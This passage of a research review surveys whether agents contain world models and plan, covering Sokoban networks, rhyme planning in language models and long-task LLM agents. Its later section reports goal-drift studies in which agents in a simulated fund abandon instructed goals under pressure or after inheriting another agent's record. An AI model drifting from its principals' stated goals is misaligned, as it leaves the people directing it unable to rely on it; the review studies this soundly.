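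In practice such tests are easy to find, because no real machine could store the table. The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes this point about machine-learning models, which have too little memory to store a precomputed response to every situation. A machine of realistic size that handles a vast range of situations must work out at least some of its responses.

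So planning and reacting differ in what happens inside the system, and the difference can show in behaviour when someone sets a new goal. The table has no entry for a goal the programmers left out, but a planner can combine information it already has about the effects of its actions to reach that goal.

### What a general agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked how much an agent must know about its surroundings to achieve many different goals. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for several things, including video generators and learned simulators.

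Two numbers describe the agent. The goal depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals it can handle in sequence. For a cleaning robot, "clean the kitchen, clean the living room, return to the charger" has depth 3. The failure rate *d* limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The limit must hold for every goal up to depth *n*, including either-or goals such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer".

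The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in. Given the same history and goal, it always acts in the same way. Under these conditions, someone who observes only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

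|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))]

For *P* = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth *n* | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | no limit |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

The bound of 0.75 at depth 2 is useless, because guessing 0.5 for any probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101 the bound is ten times smaller. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of depth 1,001 must contain a fairly accurate model.

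Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 with *d* = 0.1 is about 0.005, almost five times *P*. An agent can therefore be highly competent by this standard without having learned whether an event happens once in a thousand attempts or never.

### Reading a model from either-or choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to infer that figure from the robot's choices. She gives it this goal: "Either turn left now, and then have the door open on at most *k* of 50 pushes, or turn right now, and have it open on more than *k*." Each push counts as two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, so with the initial turn the goal has a depth of 101.

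The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best to choose the more likely alternative. When *k* is 10, it should turn right, and when *k* is 45, it should turn left. As the experimenter raises *k* from zero, a perfect robot first turns left at 35. Dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.7. The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every state until she has the whole model.

An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative as long as that is at least half as likely as the other. In this example it would first turn left when *k* is 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate would be wrong by at most 0.02. The theorem's bound for the same case is about 0.09, which is quite loose.

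A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent can be perfect without containing any information about the probabilities. If one button opens a door more often than another, the agent only has to press the better one. It presses the same button whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

### Is the world its own best model?

Rodney Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert, held that "the world is its own best model". On this view, a robot that can look at its surroundings does not need to store a description of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent does need such a description if it has to handle many multi-step goals.

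The door example shows why, because the robot has to turn left or right before the first push, when there is nothing yet to observe. Once it has turned, it can find the door by looking where it is going, much as Brooks recommended. Looking saves the robot from having to remember what is in front of it, but is no substitute for an estimate of what will happen over the next 50 pushes.

The theorem doesn't count against Herbert, which had one built-in task and could not take instructions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a policy optimal for a single reward contains only part of the information about its environment. A rough count makes this plausible. With 20 states and 5 actions, a rule that assigns one action to each state carries about 46 bits of information. That is too little to specify with any precision the set of probabilities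 for each of the environment's 100 state-action pairs.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed more broadly in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's proof shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a good regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way, but it could respond to every state in the same way, and such a regulator is hardly a model of the system.

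### How far the theorem reaches

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The bet on 50 pushes allows for 2⁵⁰ different orders of success and failure, but the simpler version needs only two sequences, such as "the door opens three times running" or "it stays shut five times running". *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reaches a similar result for partly observed environments by letting the experimenter restart the agent and question it again.

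Cifuentes also points out an odd consequence of these goals having no deadline. An agent can use its knowledge only to choose the first step, then wander at random until it happens to reach the door, and still do as well as possible. He suspects that the result for partly observed environments might fail if the agent lost credit for taking too long. His version also defines the goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

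A more basic difficulty is that few real agents are competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that ignores its history will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some goal, if the goals can be deep enough. The original theorem still holds for a fixed depth, but such an agent cannot meet the theorem's condition at every depth.

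Lu and colleagues therefore look for the transitions that an agent handles well, and show that its implied model must be accurate for those transitions. In one of their mazes, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at places that had passed this check. When they put a pen and paper at places that had failed it, the agent often went round in circles. However, they need the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, before they can run the check.

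### Containing a model and planning with it

The conference version of the 2025 paper is titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", because the theorem shows only that someone can recover a world model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses that model to plan. A version of Block's table with an entry for every history and every goal up to depth 1,001 would meet the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could recover an accurate world model from it, even though the machine only looks up entries.

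Their experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers gave each agent an explicit world model and made it plan with that model. They built the agents for a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered each agent's model from its choices alone. With questions of depth up to 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the method works even where the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but leaves open whether agents without one would develop it.

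*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had only cached values. A rat might store a value of 8 for a lever, but the probability of a pellet can't be worked out from that number alone. If the rat also stores the lever's value for a goal in which a pellet counts as 1 and everything else as 0, that second value is the probability. Cached values for enough goals can therefore determine the whole model. One goal may be too few. In a maze with a single target, for example, squares equally far from the target have the same value, so they can't be told apart by their values.

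The researchers trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to any of four positions. They then extracted a model from its controller's cached values. The model predicted the arm's movements very accurately, although the values were rough. The researchers used it to work out how to make the joints turn at a chosen speed, a kind of goal not used in training, and the result was close to the best possible. The controller stored values only for the four positions, so the researchers' separate program did all the planning for the new goal.

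## Do trained neural networks form plans inside themselves?

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent contains a world model, but not that it uses that model to plan. To find out whether a trained neural network plans, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read something from a network's activations, such as which way a box will move ten steps from now. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer *k*, the probe multiplies the activations *g* by a list of weights *w*ₖ and adds up the results:

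score of answer *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

It then picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on new cases, the information is present in the activations.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its numbers several places ahead, but the model needs no plan to write them. The probe may also work out a plan itself. If a model reads a description of a maze, its activations contain traces of the whole maze, and a probe might learn to reconstruct a route that the model never computed. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, adds that a failed probe does not show that a plan is absent, because the probe may be too weak to find it.

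An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations so that they represent a different plan, then checks whether the behaviour changes to match. One method, called steering, adds a set of numbers to the activations, such as the probe's own weights for the desired answer:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

Another method, patching, replaces activations with ones from a run on a different input. The reasoning resembles that of a devaluation test. Any large disturbance can alter behaviour, so researchers also need to try random changes of a similar size.

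### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and his colleagues designed a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and it updates this memory three times before each move. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

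Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's memory than when given only the board, so they were not simply computing the answers from the board.

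The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, much like a two-way search. Sometimes the network formed a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, the plan came to match the player's later moves more closely.

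They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally chose the short one. The researchers steered squares on the short route towards "never", and the start of the long route towards the direction it required. The network then solved this percentage of puzzles by the long route, with the results of random changes in brackets:

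| Route changed | Memory layer 1 | Memory layer 2 | Memory layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| Box's | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

The random changes had very uneven effects, but the probe's weights did better in every layer.

These puzzles were simple, and either route led to a solution. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used much harder ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the network's memory to send a box in a different direction, it went that way in 49% of cases. The edits often failed when the push would trap a box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as a success if they could redirect the box in any of the other three directions without trapping it. When they stopped intervening,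 the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The study also gives an example of a probe that finds information with little influence on the player's moves. A probe for the player's direction predicted fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the boxes. But editing that direction changed the player's move in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. Bush and colleagues had far more success with the player's route, probably because they changed squares all along it, whereas Taufeeque's team changed only the current square.

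### Pacing to gain time

Early in a puzzle, the network sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training encouraged this pacing, despite a small penalty for every step, because it gives the network time to improve its plan. At the start of a circle, the plan scored 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at similar moments when the network was not pacing. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times.

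Giving the network six free steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing still was almost the same. The extra time also seems to keep the network from pushing the first box onto a target too early. In puzzles that it solved only with extra time, it otherwise made this push about four steps too soon. Rats may similarly gain time to plan when they pause at a junction in a maze.

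### How the network builds its plan

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network makes these plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not only due to the number of channels.

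The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. If a route runs into a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The connections encode where a push will move a box, so they contain part of a world model. The network learned this from rewards alone.

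In 2024, the team tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it compared several plans and chose the one with the highest predicted value. The later work shows that it does hold competing routes at the same time, and mostly selects the one that first connects a box to a target. This favours short routes without calculating their length. So the network does evaluate its plans, as Bush and colleagues require, but mainly by discarding routes that are blocked or slow to connect.

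### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. They can write out a plan as text, but they may also do latent planning, which happens in their activations and does not appear in the text. Rhyming poems are convenient for studying latent planning because when a line has to rhyme with an earlier one, the constraint on its last word is known before the line begins.

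*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. It approximates the model's workings with 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often represent one recognisable concept. Asked to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

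Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it, describing the hunger as a powerful habit. They injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with that word. In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only when the researchers changed them at the line break.

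This is good evidence that Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often Haiku does this. Their method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen turned these observations into two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" early, but that would not be backward planning, since the model can write "is" without knowing which city comes next.

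A better test is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to have settled on "accountant" or another word that starts with a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen gave such sentences to five open models from the Qwen-3 family, whose sizes range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training:

| Parameters | Writes "an" where it belongs | Features for the planned word |
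|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes, and more often in the larger model | far more active when it succeeds than when it fails |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | many active whether or not it succeeds |

All five models wrote "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but "a" is far more common in English than "an", so a model can usually choose it correctly without planning. Switching off the planned-word features made the models worse at "an" but hardly affected "a". Making the features five times stronger corrected many of the errors on "an", even in the middle-sized models.

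The "accountant" feature seems to favour the word "an" through other features rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened it but froze the rest of the model's features, the benefit largely disappeared. The larger models also chose correctly between "there is" and "there are" when the next word was a number they had to calculate. The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but these phrases are harder to explain that way.

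The researchers found much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they did plan forward. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines had. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning, and near its end they used the first line to get the rhyme. Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained a feature for a particular coming word, which could help set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

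### Why the studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported both forward and backward planning in all of them. When they steered each model towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the second line often changed well before its last word. For example, a line ending in "where true joy will sing" became one ending in "bathed in a golden light".

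To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the rest. It supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had kept the first line in place and the steering switched on, so a model could reach the new rhyme from either version of the second line. This may have hidden a weak effect of the earlier words. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the results probably differ more because of the tests than because of the models.

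The two studies also judged the choice between "a" and "an" by different standards. Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in how often the model used each word after steering, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose correctly without steering. A small model could show the shift and still fail to choose correctly. Because Maar and colleagues took their steering numbers from whole questions whose answers needed "an", steering might have influenced the choice of "an" directly, as well as influencing the noun.

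A further question is where the model keeps the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The results for four of the larger models show how often the new line took the other poem's rhyme:

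| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break, as Haiku had. About halfway through its layers, it transferred the rhyme from the last word to the line break, mostly through five of the components that carry information between tokens. The other models kept relying on the last word, although in some of them a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems, but the contrast is very large.

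This affects how to interpret the results of Maar and colleagues, who in most models could steer the rhyme effectively only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is a little like changing the wording of that line, so any model that can rhyme should respond, whether or not it has already chosen a word. Their test with the first line removed is better evidence of planning, because it shows that the rhyme influenced words in the second line before the last one.

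Nainani, Watts and colleagues set a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They count a feature as part of a plan only if it favours a specific later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. They gave the carrot poem to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote that word, so the model had apparently improvised.

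The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs of items by their second element, which the code refers to as element 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model improvised in other tasks and elsewhere in the same program. Nainani and colleagues excluded later words that already appeared in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to the prompt. Their test could therefore miss some real plans.

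Differences in training may explain why the Sokoban network plans more than most of these language models. The network learns from the consequences of its own moves, and one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. A language model usually learns to predict the next word of a finished text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", its next prediction is still based on the correct "an" from the text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models trained on the results of their own output may plan more.

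### How far ahead, and along how many paths?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a small model's activations before it starts writing are related to its activations at later steps. They compressed both into short codes, *A* and *B*, and calculated their mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

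This is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two are unrelated, it is zero.

When the model wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When it had to find a path between two points in a network, the early activations held more information about the second stop on a short path than about the first. That could mean the model worked backward from the destination, as the Sokoban network partly does.

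Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave a model path-finding puzzles, each with two correct paths and one wrong one. When the model chose one correct path, its early activations held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the wrong one. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The researchers conclude that the model retains alternatives. But both correct paths could be worked out from the prompt, and they did not intervene to test whether the model used this information.

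Sion used a probe to look for the paths a model did not choose, and failed to find them. In the main preplanned test, the probe got both members of a pair of puzzles right 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later experiment, where the probe could not identify the unchosen path by elimination, its accuracy was 52%, hardly better than guessing. By Sion's own argument, these results do not show that the model never represented the other path.

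### Nested plans or single targets?

To follow a nested plan, a system has to hold one goal while it works on another, and the Sokoban network does something like this. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that one set of channels stores the second box's move well in advance, while another set controls the first box's move. Once the first box has passed, the stored move transfers to the channels that control immediate action. Routes compete only in these immediate-action channels, so the stored move does not compete with the current one.

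This is quite close to a goal put on hold. However, the goal is only a move across a square, and it is less clear that the network also represents a higher goal that the move serves, such as getting this box onto that target. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to identify the next box and the next target. The probes were moderately accurate, but edits based on either probe had the intended effect in only about 5% of cases. That counts against a separate level of the plan that decides which box comes next, although a better intervention might still find one. Another test would be to move the second box's target while the first box was still on its way, then check whether only the second route changed.

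The plans found in language models are simpler. In the carrot poem, "rabbit" is the target and the comparison leading up to it is a means of getting there, so the plan has at most two levels. "Habit" is an alternative ending, not a third level. The model also has to keep the target for only a few words, all of which lead towards it, whereas the letter-writer kept her goal through a whole morning of other things. None of these experiments made a model put a planned word aside, finish something unrelated and then come back to it. The models tested were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with model size.

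## How do AI agents keep a goal through a long task, and how do they lose it?

A language model planning a rhyme has to keep its plan for only a few words, but people now give models tasks that take hundreds of steps. For these tasks, they use a language model agent, which is a model run in a loop with tools and memory. On each pass, a program gives the model its instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a request, such as "run the tests", and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished.

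By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers commonly measure progress by the length of task that models complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a person would need. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, cite a 2025 finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

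### A plan written in text

Suppose someone asks an agent to stop a booking website from crashing on 29 February, and to make sure that all the website's tests still pass. The agent might work like this:

1. It writes a task list: find the cause, fix it, run all the tests.
2. It searches the code, finds a faulty function that adds a year to a date, and ticks off the first item.
3. It tries to run the function, but a software library is missing. It adds "install the library" to the list, above "fix it".
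4. It installs the library, sees that the function now runs, and ticks off the new item.
5. It rewrites the function.
6. It asks another agent to look for the same mistake elsewhere. That agent finds one in the code for invoices and reports back.
7. The record has nearly filled the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The agent writes a note of the goal, what it has done and what remains, and the program clears the older text.
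8. It reads the note, corrects the invoices, runs all the tests and reports that they pass.

The user's request is the stored goal, and the open items on the list are waiting subgoals. While the agent installs the library, "fix it" is on hold. The agent returns to it once the function runs, as shown by the output of its tools. During step 6, the main agent's goals stay in its own record, so the other agent doesn't need the information about 29 February. The note then preserves the goals when the task exceeds the limit of the context window.

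*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) models an agent as a function that maps its history of calls and observations to its next call. The written history plays the same role as the typist's two-way switch.

However, a list in the history doesn't necessarily control what the agent does. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that the reasons a model writes down may not reflect the computation behind its answer. A researcher could check by secretly deleting an item from the list and seeing whether the agent skips that step. Researchers use the same kind of test for latent planning, but text is much easier to edit than activations.

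Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), however, judge in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that most current systems are reactive, partly because their memory remains largely outside the model and their goals come from someone else's instructions. But where a goal is stored matters less than whether it still controls action when the time comes to pursue it. An agent with an empty record has no task to return to, but people also rely on things outside their heads, as when the letter-writer finds her place from the half-finished sentence on her desk.

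### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent pursues a subgoal only when it needs to. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a walled grid. The model chose one move at a time towards a goal square.

In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of the few moves that were not the best available, 75% went towards the key.

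If seeing a key were enough to make the agent fetch it, the agent should have done so far more often than 17% of the time. So when there was a door, the agent probably fetched the key mainly because of the door. But the key itself also had some influence, much as the envelope prompted the letter-writer to write the old address. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress that association when a key was of no use in the task.

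The 75% figure is less striking than it looks, because on open ground about half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given square. If the key lies away from the goal, an even larger share of the wrong moves bring the agent closer to the key. The agent also picks up the key just by stepping on its square, so it may sometimes have picked it up by accident. Another version, with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, gives clearer evidence. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

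The test with the door does not show that the agent can set a goal aside and return to it later. The agent could see the whole grid at every step, a design the researchers chose partly to remove the need for memory. Before each move, it could have worked out anew whether it still needed the key or already had it and should head for the door.

### Is the agent unable, or not trying?

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids. In the basic task, 97% of its moves were the best available on grids 7 squares wide, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide. It may have pursued the goal less consistently on the larger grids, or they may have been harder for it.

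Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to separate these explanations. They measure goal-directedness relative to the abilities that a task requires, so an agent scores badly only if it fails to use abilities it has. As a simplified example, suppose an agent must measure some blocks and then stack them. In separate tests, it measures correctly 90% of the time and stacks correctly 80% of the time. If it used both abilities fully and its errors were independent, it would complete the task 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 36% of the time, it achieves half of what it could. According to Arghal and colleagues, the 2025 study found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

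Arghal and colleagues tried to separate ability from goal-directedness. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then checked whether each move was right on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This could mean that the agent was pursuing its goal with a faulty map. However, some wrong moves will look right on any inaccurate map by chance, and overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one did (about 87% compared with 82.5%).

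Another probe tried to read the agent's next ten moves. It used activations from either before or after the model wrote out its reasoning:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, and reasoning seems to shift the emphasis to the next move. But altering activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves. The researchers had to alter all the layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found.

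### Goal drift

Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, which closely matches the idea of a goal in abeyance, the agent's main goal might be to reduce the emissions of the companies the fund owns, but its instructions tell it to maximise profits first, until the fund reaches a certain size, such as $5 billion. The agent has to look up the fund's value, recognise when it has passed that size, and return to the main goal without a reminder, which then means selling the high-emission stocks it bought earlier.

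Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. All of them drifted more when they had spent longer on the temporary goal.

In another experiment the agent had one goal throughout, but received news stories and emails that favoured a different one without telling it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that the agent spent on suitable stocks, compared with its share without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The models drifted in both directions, but more readily towards low emissions.

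Stronger wording of the goal, such as "your one and only goal", reduced drift in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

*D* = 0.5 − 0.5(*S* − *M*)/*T*

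where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. If an agent has 60% in suitable stocks, 20% in unsuitable ones and 20% in cash, *D* is 0.3. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from a weaker agent. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from the goal, then a newer model continued from its record for ten more. Although the instructions still stated the original goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally drifted further. Versions that reason before they answer drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

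The inherited record must have caused this drift, because the same models had kept to the goal without it. Arike and colleagues had already found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to continue patterns in the record. In this respect, drift resembles a habit that strengthens with repetition, except that here another agent had repeated the actions. The goal stayed in the agents' instructions the whole time, so they had not forgotten it. That makes drift more like human goal neglect, in which people can state a rule and still fail to follow it.

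The goal-switching test gave a similar result. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models reliably recognised when the temporary goal had ended. But in the longest version in which they took over from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within ten steps. The others returned to the main goal when investing new money but did not sell the stocks bought for the temporary goal.

Some of this apparent drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal. With less explicit instructions it often fell short, although its messages suggested it was trying to follow them.

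Resisting drift also takes more than obeying the highest-ranking instruction. Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that directly contradicted the goal in the models' main instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the main instructions every time. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, although it had drifted badly after taking over from the weaker agent.

A further experiment placed the agents in an emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. An inherited record had a very different effect there than in the fund. The emergency room is also a poor test of whether an agent can keep a goal, because an agent that starts treating the sickest first may be objecting to its instructions rather than losing track of them.

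### Plans checked step by step

Even an agent that keeps its goal may plan badly. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how well models plan on 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The models read each task in ordinary English, such as assigning work to servers without exceeding their capacity, and a hidden formal description determined whether every action was allowed and whether the goal had been reached.

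In the offline condition, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online condition, an agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation at any time, but one forbidden action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, while no combination solved more than 40% online.

This is surprising, since acting step by step should be no harder: the agent can read the whole description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. It also had enough turns to be careful. If the shortest solution took 10 actions, the agent was allowed 30 calls and needed only 25 to read the task, check the situation before every action and report that it had finished. But the agents mostly didn't consult what Brooks called the world's best model, the world itself. They acted far more often than they checked the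 situation, and most failed attempts ended with a forbidden action.

More elaborate methods did not clearly help, though some used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan. Online, agents with a memory of past failures or a second model as a critic did no better than ReAct, a basic loop that alternates written reasoning with actions.

The agents were worst at recognising that a task was impossible, which they did in fewer than 10% of attempts. A BDI agent with single-minded commitment drops an intention once it believes that success is impossible, but this rule doesn't help an agent that never forms that belief. Each task was a separate attempt, so success on most earlier tasks does not explain the models' reluctance to stop.

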